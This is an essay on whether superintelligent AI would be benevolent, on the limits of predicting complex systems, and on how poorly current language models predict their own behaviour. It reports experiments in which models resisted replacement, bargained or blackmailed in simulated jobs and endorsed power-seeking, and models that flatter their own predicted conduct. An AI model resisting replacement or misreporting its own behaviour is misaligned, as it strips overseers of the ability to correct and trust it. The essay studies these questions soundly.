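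These were informal classroom polls, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, people use their general intelligence to make moral judgements. It wouldn't follow that anyone with enough general intelligence will make good moral judgements or act on them, since a con artist also needs to understand other people very well.

Railton's evidence for the other half of the connection is that people without moral sensitivity tend to have other problems. According to research he cites, psychopaths have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad consequences, even for themselves. He grants that "Machiavellian" people, who exploit others for their own benefit, can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time. But he thinks exploiting a community is a different skill from building one that learns well. Self-driving cars that share their driving data, for instance,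 should learn to drive safely much faster than cars that don't. He concludes that humans are worth more to a superintelligent machine as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that the machine should be able to see this.

Whether a superhuman AI would benefit from cooperating with people depends on whether they have anything to contribute. A car benefits from other cars' data because they have been on roads it hasn't. A superhuman AI might get most of the help it needs from copies of itself. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it no longer does, so its cooperation isn't benevolence. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, and he puts some of his hope in people letting machines "grow up socially".

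### An agent that can question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear a superintelligence with a terrible goal use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI would need a greater degree of the general intelligence that humans have. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

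They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to decide what the problem is in the first place and may give up a battle to win the war. People often make the general's kind of decision. For example, an adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a massively improved version of AlphaGo. In frightening stories about AI, this program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't think that stabbing someone hurts them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second. They argue that if it can reason far enough beyond the game to plan the conquest of the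 world, it should also be able to question its goal.

A program that wanted to manipulate people would have to know that stabbing hurts them. Dung (2024) argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that such a program may also be able to reconsider its goal and still have no motive to change it. If I want my football team to win, I have a reason not to start supporting the other team, because then I would stop helping mine. Similarly, a program that only wants to win at Go would judge a change of goal by how many games it would win afterwards, and caring about people wouldn't help it win more.

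People sometimes change their final goals. Dung answers that they don't give up their most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that a machine's goals may work differently from a human's. The food example is only partly convincing, because hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for political causes. They presumably still felt hungry, but other goals outweighed the drive to eat. Dung's reply works best for an agent with one final goal. An agent with several conflicting goals has to settle the conflict, and it might do this by moral reflection.

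Such an agent would need a standard for judging its goals. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, notes that comparing one supposedly final value with another seems to require a further standard. If the AI's standard came from its training, better reasoning would help it apply that standard more consistently, whatever it was.

Intelligence could therefore make an AI behave better if its goal were already good. Suppose the manager tells her purchasing AI to buy "responsibly", and it wants to. It still has to work out what responsible buying involves and find out, for example, whether a supplier's workers are safe. A more intelligent AI with the same final goal would do this sooner and be harder to fool.

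Müller and Cannon still think a very capable system with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage, and they say their argument may contain a mistake.

### From moral truth to moral motivation

In 2018, the mathematician Olle Häggström described a way in which benevolence might follow from intelligence with certainty. Dung reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. There are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. (This is moral realism.)
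2. It is possible to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. (This is a strong form of moral internalism.)
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would necessarily be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

Dung points out that the premises are reasonably popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true.

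The argument requires both realism and internalism. The two shares add up to 106.53%, so at least 6.53% of these specialists must hold both views, and at most 41.18% can. If the views were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.6535 × 0.4118). The actual share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also accept only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet such a condition.

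The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because other motivations can outweigh the one it establishes. A smoker can be motivated to quit and still smoke twenty cigarettes a day. An AI with a slight motivation to spare people and a strong motivation to make paperclips would satisfy the fourth line of the argument but still make paperclips at people's expense.

Dung has a more basic objection, which applies even if strong internalism is true. An amoralist understands morality very well in theory but doesn't care about it. A professor of ethics, for example, might write excellent papers and give her friends wise advice, yet feel no inclination to follow any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist. They say only that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. If a superintelligence said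 that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would likewise conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

Someone could insist that a mind that can't make sincere moral judgements is missing some knowledge and so doesn't count as a superintelligence. The argument would then succeed by definition, but people would still have to worry about a machine that outperformed them at everything else.

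### Moral progress and the growth of knowledge

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch argues that people can make progress in morality as they do in science, by proposing new ideas and criticising them, and that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. Some of his readers infer that a mind far better than ours at finding explanations would also be morally better. They find it hard to believe that a mind could master physics and not see what is wrong with murder.

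Dung cites a historical example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that seems to support this. Very few great scientists backed the Nazis. Unlike much of the population, most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler. Werner Heisenberg, who stayed, is the most striking exception.

The departure of scholars from Nazi Germany is weak evidence that intelligence made them see the truth about Nazism. A law of April 1933 drove most Jewish scholars out of German universities. Many of those who left therefore had little choice, and they did not need unusual intelligence to oppose a regime that persecuted them. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis and campaigned against what they called Jewish physics.

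History gives some support to Deutsch's broader claim, since many moral reforms followed long public arguments. But the people who were suffering often had to take part in those arguments before anything changed. Frederick Douglass, for example, had escaped from slavery before he began to campaign against it. Many educated people profited from slavery, and most of them didn't reason their way out of it unaided. A superhuman AI with a mistaken moral idea might have nobody who could correct it.

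### What the orthogonality thesis claims

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary while the other stays the same. In Bostrom's words, "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ...". The phrase "more or less" leaves room for odd exceptions, such as an agent that wants above all to be stupid.

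Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reasoning, or skill at finding means to an end. His well-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. It turns all matter, including people, into paperclips, and its intelligence makes it better at doing so.

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims:

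- Possible: a superintelligence with a terrible final goal could exist.
- Likely: intelligence tells us so little about an agent's goals that a superintelligence would probably have goals that are bad for people.
- Likely under actual training: the methods that developers really use would probably produce a superintelligence with such goals.

Bostrom's wording expresses only the claim about possibility. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower thesis in *General purpose intelligence: arguing the orthogonality thesis*. He first argued that superintelligent agents with almost arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He then argued that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly.

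None of this shows what humans are likely to build. It is surely possible to breed a dog that is as clever as a border collie and bites everyone, but that is little help to a family estimating the risk of getting one from a breeder. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay for the effective altruism community, warns that readers often infer that something is likely because it is possible. In a small poll connected with the essay, 14 of 16 people thought the orthogonality thesis implied that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 picked an answer about theoretical possibility.

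The essay lists several ways intelligence and decent goals could go together in practice. Developers don't want to destroy the world, and giving an AI acceptable goals might not be much harder than giving it any others. An AI might also need some genuine sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well, which resembles Railton's suggestion. These are conjectures, but the claim about possibility isn't evidence against them.

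Still, if that claim is true, the manager can't conclude that an AI will be good merely because it is superintelligent. She needs to know something about how its developers made it.

### Rewards and the goals they produce

Dung offers some evidence about actual training. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to score well on a reward function that its developers specify. He notes that developers can train a system to do well on more or less any reward function, provided that rewards aren't too rare. Some programs that play video games have learned to pursue a pointless goal with great skill, collecting points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. If the reward function sets a system's goal, then the goal is independent of the skill with which the system pursues it.

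This evidence comes mostly from narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether developers could use an arbitrary reward function to train a system to solve a wide range of complicated real-world problems. Perhaps only some reward functions can produce such broad abilities, which would limit the goals a superintelligence could have. He is also unsure how far his argument applies beyond reinforcement learning.

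Language models make this question pressing because much of their knowledge comes from predicting human writing rather than from rewards for good answers. Nobody has produced comparable general knowledge by rewarding a system for paperclips alone. But rewards later in training may still shape the system's goals. A system can also learn a goal that its developers never meant to reward, as with the robot that painted the floor red.

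### Counting the possible goals

A popular argument for expecting an AI to have bad goals is that many final goals are possible, and only a tiny fraction of them would be acceptable to people. Unless something steers an AI towards that fraction, the argument goes, it will almost certainly end up with a goal outside it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, asking why anyone should expect to hit such a small target without a specific reason.

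The counting argument assumes that every goal, or at least every goal compatible with the training, is about equally likely. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed this assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), objecting that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything useful. They were responding mainly to a version of the argument about AI systems that pretend to share their makers' goals.

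Suppose a network has learned to label a set of photos as cats or dogs, and we give it 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to label the new photos, and a network could in principle produce any of them while still labelling the old photos perfectly. Only about 1.9 × 10¹³ of these ways get at least 90 of the new photos right. If every way were equally likely, the chance of doing that well would be about one in 65 quadrillion. Trained networks regularly do that well because training strongly favours some solutions over others, and we can't tell which ones it favours by counting them.

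This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that training will favour good goals. A network learns to tell cats from dogs because its training photos contain plenty of information about the difference. A purchasing AI's training may contain very little information about the difference between serving the company and pleasing whoever reviews its work. If training favours simple solutions, it might even favour pleasing the reviewer. Anyone trying to predict the AI's goal therefore has to study what training does rather than count possible goals.

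### Values learned from human writing

Language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people keeping promises, comforting friends and arguing about justice, and very few of people who cared only about a single goal such as making paperclips. This is a reason to expect training to give them recognisably human values rather than values drawn at random from all possible goals.

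Training on human text doesn't give us reason to expect language models to have only the best human values. *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review essay, suggests that developers arguably already follow Railton's advice, since language models learn to conform to community standards. But whoever chooses the training text also chooses which community's standards the model learns. The essay suggests that an AI that learns from text on the internet will be "as vulgar and racist as many of us are".

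Developers can then use further training to bring out the helpful and honest characters in the text and discourage the cruel ones. How well this works is uncertain, partly because knowing how someone thinks is different from sharing their motives. A model needs to know how both kind people and tyrants think to predict what they would write, so its ability to write a kind letter isn't enough to show which of the two it would resemble if it had great power. Most human writers never had such power, so even their good behaviour is limited evidence of what their values would lead to in a superhuman AI.

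### Kinder than people, or kinder than people are to chickens?

If a superhuman AI acquired ordinary human values, the way humans treat less intelligent beings would be relevant to predicting its behavior. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that humans slaughter about 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Many of these birds spend their short lives in crowded sheds. Most people who eat chickens don't hate them, but they like the taste and the price and give little weight to the birds' welfare.

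This is an obvious problem for the idea that intelligence makes a species kind. But humans also pass laws against cruelty to animals, and some give up meat because of an argument, which other predators don't do. Intelligence seems to have given people the ability to care about other species without making most people care very much.

"More benevolent than humans" can therefore mean different things. An AI that treated people slightly better than people treat chickens would in one sense be more benevolent than humans, but it would be a catastrophe for people. An AI that treated people as a good doctor treats her patients would be welcome. An AI that was kinder than humans to every creature might interfere with human plans to protect animals. For example, an AI that buys food for a staff canteen might refuse to order eggs from caged hens, even if the manager told it to.

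Moral standards also change. If a superintelligent AI had arrived in 1800 and its makers had given it the accepted values of a slave-owning society, it would have helped planters run their plantations. Almost everyone today would be horrified by this, but its makers would have considered it a success because the AI did what they thought was right. Its owners would have considered it defective if it had freed the slaves instead.

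The example shows that agreeing with people isn't the same as being benevolent. An AI that was morally better than its makers would disagree with them about something, and so would an AI with bad values. Its makers couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which kind they had. They could listen to its reasons, but a superhuman AI might be very good at making bad reasons sound convincing.

The makers in 1800 could have consulted people who opposed slavery. Abolitionists had already published their arguments, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had been in revolt since 1791. The values we attribute to an age are often those of the people who were in charge. The way the makers stated the AI's goal would also have mattered. An AI with the goal of preserving accepted practices would have kept slavery, whereas one with the goal of treating people justly might have discovered that its makers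 were wrong about what justice requires.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) makes a related distinction between ethics that designers impose on an AI and an "AI's own ethics". To have its own ethics, Lu requires an AI to be able to derive moral principles itself, to intend to do right by them, and to be able to revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Such an AI could have rejected slavery in 1800. But it could just as well reject something that people are right about, because Lu's conditions concern how an AI arrives at its principles, not whether they are good.

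Lu argues that current language models do not meet these conditions because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word. This is hard to reconcile with Lu's own view that a system's abilities matter, not the process behind them.

### When virtue makes an AI harder to control

Even a morally excellent AI might not be safe for people. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin mentions in passing that an AI that values human life may be more dangerous to humanity than one that doesn't. It might, for instance, keep everyone indoors to prevent accidents. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically. A superintelligence might accept that conclusion, although Müller and Cannon don't endorse it.

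Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, ran experiments to test whether virtue conflicts with safety. They wrote three sets of principles, or constitutions, for language models. The first described a virtuous agent based on Aristotle's ethics, one that pursues excellence, is honest and just, and has a sense of its own worth and independence. The second followed Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave", who accepts a superior's goals and cares for those he serves. The third was a generic constitution for a helpful and harmless assistant.

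For each constitution, the researchers had a model criticise and rewrite answers until they fitted the principles, then trained other models on the rewritten answers. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, and repeated the main tests with larger ones. To measure the risk of losing control, they asked the small models whether they agreed with 779 statements, such as that the best way to achieve their goals is to obtain as much power as possible. They also gave larger models jobs in simulated organisations. In some of these tests, the model read staff emails showing that its employer planned to replace it or require approval for its actions. It could accept the decision, argue, bargain or blackmail someone.

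The virtuous models endorsed more of the risky statements than the other models did, and further training on the virtuous constitution made them endorse even more. In the simulated jobs, they also resisted human decisions more than the subordinate models did. But they were good at refusing requests for help with weapons, harassment or crime, while the subordinate models were the most likely to comply. An AI that obeys whoever is in charge is easier to control, but it is also more useful to a criminal who is in charge.

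The study's title overstates its results. Del Pinal and colleagues use "existential risk" to mean dispositions that would make a very capable AI more independent and better able to control people. They didn't measure whether it would want to hurt anyone. They say virtuous AI systems might decide to let people flourish, but their point is that this "would not be entirely up to us".

The virtuous constitution also told the models to value their independence and self-worth, so it isn't surprising that they objected to losing some of that independence. A different idea of virtue could lead to different behaviour. A good surgeon who is new to a hospital accepts supervision because her colleagues can't yet know how good she is. An AI could similarly accept correction because people have no reliable way to check its values. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other ideals of a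 good life for an AI, but suspect that an ideal without the risky traits would be close to subordination.

Railton thinks it more dangerous to build a highly capable AI that can't question its goals than one that can. An AI that can question its goals might refuse an order that would hurt people, but it might also refuse an order to shut down. Suppose a manager tells her AI to buy from a supplier whose safety certificates are forged, and it refuses. The next day, it objects to her plan to replace it. She would probably be grateful for the refusal once she learned about the certificates. To decide how to respond to the objection, she would need to know whether the AI's judgement is better than hers, and she can't find that out simply by asking it.

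## How far ahead complex systems can be predicted

Suppose the manager somehow learned that her AI had better judgement than she did and wanted what was good for the company. She still couldn't say what it would order three months from now, because that would depend on storms, strikes, prices and the decisions of several hundred suppliers, and she would have to predict those too.

Complex systems are hard to predict because small errors in a forecast can grow until the forecast is useless, some processes can only be predicted by working through every step, and some outcomes depend on more causes than anyone has measured.

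### Chaos and the predictability horizon

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different results. A forecaster never knows the starting state exactly, and her error grows exponentially. If it begins at *ε*₀ and doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days it is

*ε*(*t*) = *ε*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

Once the error reaches some size *E*, the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The time this takes is the predictability horizon:

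horizon = *T* × log₂(*E*/*ε*₀).

Better measurements make *ε*₀ smaller, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the horizon by 2 × log₂(1000) days, or about 20. Another 20 days would require a further thousandfold improvement. Extending the horizon by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

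The weather may be harder to predict than this formula suggests, because tiny errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. Selz and Craig (2026) describe how this happens in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Where there are thunderstorms, a tiny difference changes the whole pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air carry the differences outwards, and after about two weeks even the planet's largest weather patterns are different.

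Each gain in precision then extends the forecast by less than the one before. In a made-up example, halving the starting error adds two days, halving it again adds one day, and the next halving adds half a day. Further halvings can never bring the total gain above four days, so no instrument, however good, can push the horizon past a fixed limit. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the fast growth of tiny errors would become the main problem only after forecasters had cut their starting errors to about a tenth of the present size.

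### A test of the two-week limit

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a forecasting model trained on global weather records from 1979 to 2015. They ran GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and compared each forecast with the actual weather. They then calculated which small changes to each starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process over longer and longer periods.

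Adjusting the starting state improved every forecast. After ten days, the squared error was 86% lower on average and 77% lower in the least successful case. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers used more precise arithmetic and a longer period, and these forecasts stayed useful, by a common standard, for 27.5 days. On average, the changes to the starting state were about as large as the usual errors in measuring it.

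Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because finding the right starting state required knowing how the weather turned out. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, which they think would be surprising if tiny errors ruined every forecast within two weeks.

But the adjustments might be making up for faults in GraphCast. Similarly, if a billiards simulator has slightly wrong cushions, someone who knows where the real ball stopped can find an angle that makes the simulated ball stop there too, but it may not be the angle of the real shot. The researchers checked for this by giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design. The largest average drop in its error was 21%, on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Part of the gap may be because Pangu-Weather can't use all the adjusted information.

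In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast's weights instead of the starting state. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so we can't tell from a better forecast whether the error was in the starting state or the model. The researchers then adjusted both, but changed the starting state only when this also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The gap between the two models' improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%, which suggests that at least some of the adjustments corrected real errors in the starting state.

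Another objection is that models like GraphCast don't reproduce the true growth of errors. Selz and Craig ran six AI models and a conventional physics-based one from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In the physics-based model, the differences grew explosively, as theory predicts. Some of the AI models showed no fast early growth. In others, the fast growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it depended on the kind of processor the researchers used. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, concluded that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, have similar trouble. Only one of the four began with small-scale differences tiny enough to test this clearly.

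If real air amplifies tiny errors and GraphCast doesn't, a GraphCast forecast that stays accurate for a long time is weak evidence of how far ahead real weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts tracked real weather, not simulated weather, for a month, so small-scale errors may matter less to large-scale weather than meteorologists have assumed. They could be right, but the forecasts tracked the weather only after the researchers had fitted them to it, and nobody yet knows how much of that fit came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

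Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, suggest that AI weather models forecast well partly because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Their training data describe the atmosphere in large blocks, hours apart, and so leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. The researchers tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at wide intervals, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data came much closer to the true system's behavior, including its rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. A forecaster who only wants the broad pattern may therefore do better by leaving out the fast, small-scale details.

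### Processes with no shortcut

An astronomer can work out the date of an eclipse in 2100 without working out where the Moon will be every night until then. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes allow no such shortcut. Finding their state after a million steps means working through about a million steps. He called this computational irreducibility and suggested that it explains why complex systems in nature seem hard to model. Unlike chaos, it would slow even a forecaster who knew the rules and the starting state perfectly.

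Wolfram studied cellular automata, the simplest of which are rows of black and white cells that all update at once. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some produce plain stripes and others produce patterns that look random. With the right starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies to it.

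In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld showed in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that this matters less if one doesn't need every detail. They divided the row into blocks of up to four cells and replaced each block with one large cell, using a fixed translation from the block's pattern to a single colour. They then looked for a new rule for the large cells. As *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains, translating the starting row and then applying the new rule had to give the same result as applying the old rule to every small cell and translating at the end.

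They found such a translation for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110. The 16 exceptions included rule 30, whose output looks so random that Wolfram used it to generate random numbers.

Rule 146 shows how coarse-graining can create a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. From a random start, the pattern stays irregular. We can divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are. Three adjacent cells can all be black only if they and the cell on either side of them were all black one step earlier. So for a block to be black, all nine cells in it and its two neighbouring blocks must have been black three steps earlier. The blocks therefore follow a much simpler rule, in which a block is black exactly when it and both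 its neighbours were black three steps earlier. To find out whether a block is black after 3,000 steps, we can skip the steps and check whether it and the 1,000 blocks on each side were all black at the start.

This forecast is exact but not very informative. For a long random row, it is almost always "there will be no solid black blocks", which doesn't help predict the irregular pattern of individual cells. Other coarse descriptions are far more useful. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules of air in an office. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but an engineer can still calculate the air pressure, which is what matters for designing the ventilation.

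The same may be true of a superhuman AI. Perhaps nobody could predict the next thousand orders it will place without running it, but a simple regularity might still describe what share of them will go to new suppliers. So people might be able to predict its tendencies without predicting its individual actions. But somebody has to find the regularity, and it may describe the average size of an order rather than how often the AI accepts a forged safety certificate.

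### Predicting how a child's life will go

Researchers know the exact rules of the cellular automata they study, but nobody knows the rules that lead from a child's circumstances to her school grades. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well people could predict such outcomes from a lot of data.

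The data came from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken job training. The teams built their models using these outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

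The score was *R*² = 1 − (the model's total squared error)/(the total squared error from guessing the average every time). A perfect model would score 1, and one no better than guessing the average would score 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than with guessing the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89. A score of 0.05 means it was less than 3% smaller.

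The organisers also fitted a simple baseline model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married, all recorded at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or a similar measure, at age nine. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than this model. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that *R*² is difficult to compare between outcomes when some are much rarer than others. In the data the teams worked from, 6% of families had been evicted, while 21% of caregivers had lost a job.

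One explanation is that the survey left out important information. A questionnaire may not record that a neighbour helps with homework every afternoon. There is some evidence that different data can help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that a language model's analysis of essays by British children born in 1958 helped to predict how they did in cognitive tests and education. But an essay may contain much more information about a child's education than about whether her family will be evicted.

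The teams' methods are a less likely explanation, at least on their own. The teams used very different techniques, yet Salganik and colleagues found that the errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique. But all the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables. That is too few families to learn how a large number of causes interact, and a better method can't fully make up for the shortage.

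The last possibility is chance, meaning events that nothing in the data could have revealed, such as a parent dying in an accident when the child is twelve or an employer closing a factory. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study in depth to find out why their lives had been hard to predict. They think the causes they found may apply widely, and that life outcomes can remain hard to predict even with good data and complex algorithms. Forty interviews can't show how much of the error came from each cause. To measure that, researchers would have to give the teams much richer data on many more families and see how much the scores rose.

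### What a superhuman AI couldn't foresee

These limits also apply to a superhuman AI, which can't know the exact state of the atmosphere or look up an accident that hasn't happened yet. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses these limits to criticise a certain kind of story. In the story, an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person she meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because some part of the chain would be chaotic and no intelligence could predict it.

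The group compares three games. Intelligence beyond the human level doesn't help in tic-tac-toe but helps a great deal in chess. In pinball, neither a person nor a machine can plan a shot more than a few bounces ahead. How much a superhuman AI would gain from its intelligence depends on how much of life is like chess rather than pinball.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that chaos makes human behaviour partly unpredictable. Neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that this typically makes their activity unpredictable in less than a second. If an AI simulated someone's brain to find the perfect thing to say to her, the simulation would soon diverge from her actual brain. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could control a person completely, but a much weaker objection to manipulation in general. Con artists don't simulate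 anyone's neurons, and advertisers need to persuade only some of the people who see an advertisement.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, by Sotala, summarises a 2016 argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that more intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point, because looking further into an unpredictable future takes exponentially more resources. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but replies that people may be far from them. Chess masters and weather forecasters get quick, clear feedback on their mistakes and become very good at their work. Research that Sotala cites found that stockbrokers and parole officers, who don't get such feedback, perform badly. Some of their failures may be due to the limits of human learning, which an AI might not share, rather than to any limit in nature.

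In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) argues that an AI couldn't become much better at prediction just by rewriting its own code. Once it drew the best possible conclusions from its data, it would need faster hardware or more data to improve further. That seems right, but an AI with money and an internet connection could get both. Benthall says the argument isn't decisive.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors and economists had higher measured cognitive ability than mayors and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI could compete with a superhuman AI. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, because many things people do badly aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still helps when there is chaos. It suggests that chief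 executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma. It accepts only that the AI's advantage may be smaller than expected.

Several readers who commented on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* thought the argument missed the point. One wrote that an AI could imitate 10 trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, and would then be far ahead of humanity without being omniscient. Others said that intelligent agents don't have to predict everything, because they can steer events. A good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably, and people build roofs that work whatever the weather.

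Another commenter went further and said that chaos makes a system easier to control, since a tiny push now can have a large effect later. But someone who can't predict that effect can't aim the push. An agent that can predict it must still keep watching and correcting, and other agents may work against it. The steering argument is strongest when the AI can act often and see the results quickly, as when managing a warehouse. It is weaker for a single irreversible action whose effects take years to appear.

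If an AI adjusts well to events, people may be able to predict its results but not its individual actions. A purchasing AI that can't foresee next month's storms has good reason to hold spare stock and change its orders as news comes in. Its manager could then expect full shelves without knowing what the AI will order, because the orders will depend on news that neither of them has yet. Similarly, someone who sets a thermostat can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will run.

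## How well people can predict and explain today's AI systems

Nobody can test a superhuman AI yet, but the manager can test the models on sale today. She might start by asking her purchasing AI how often it would place an order without telling anyone if the price were excellent but the supplier's safety certificate looked doubtful. An honest employee could probably give her a useful answer, but language models are surprisingly bad at predicting their own behavior.

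### Asking a model about itself

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what the models did. They used nine tests of, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, cheats on a task, or breaks a company's policy while acting as an agent. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each leading model with and without written reasoning and counted the versions separately, making twelve entries in total.

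Each test covers a range of conditions. In the test of abandoning correct answers, each condition is an exam subject. The researchers measured how often each model gave in on each subject, and then tried fifteen methods of predicting these rates. They scored each method by the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the predictions don't help to tell high rates from low ones. Eight of the methods had these average scores:

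| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
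| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

When the models were given only a description and not the exact questions, their predictions about themselves were almost worthless. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer on any subject, but it did. Showing the models the exact questions helped, but their predictions were just as good when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the predictions rely on a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, and little on any special knowledge a model has of itself.

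The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The manager would therefore do better to ask her AI how often AI agents in general would hide a doubtful certificate, rather than how often it would do so itself.

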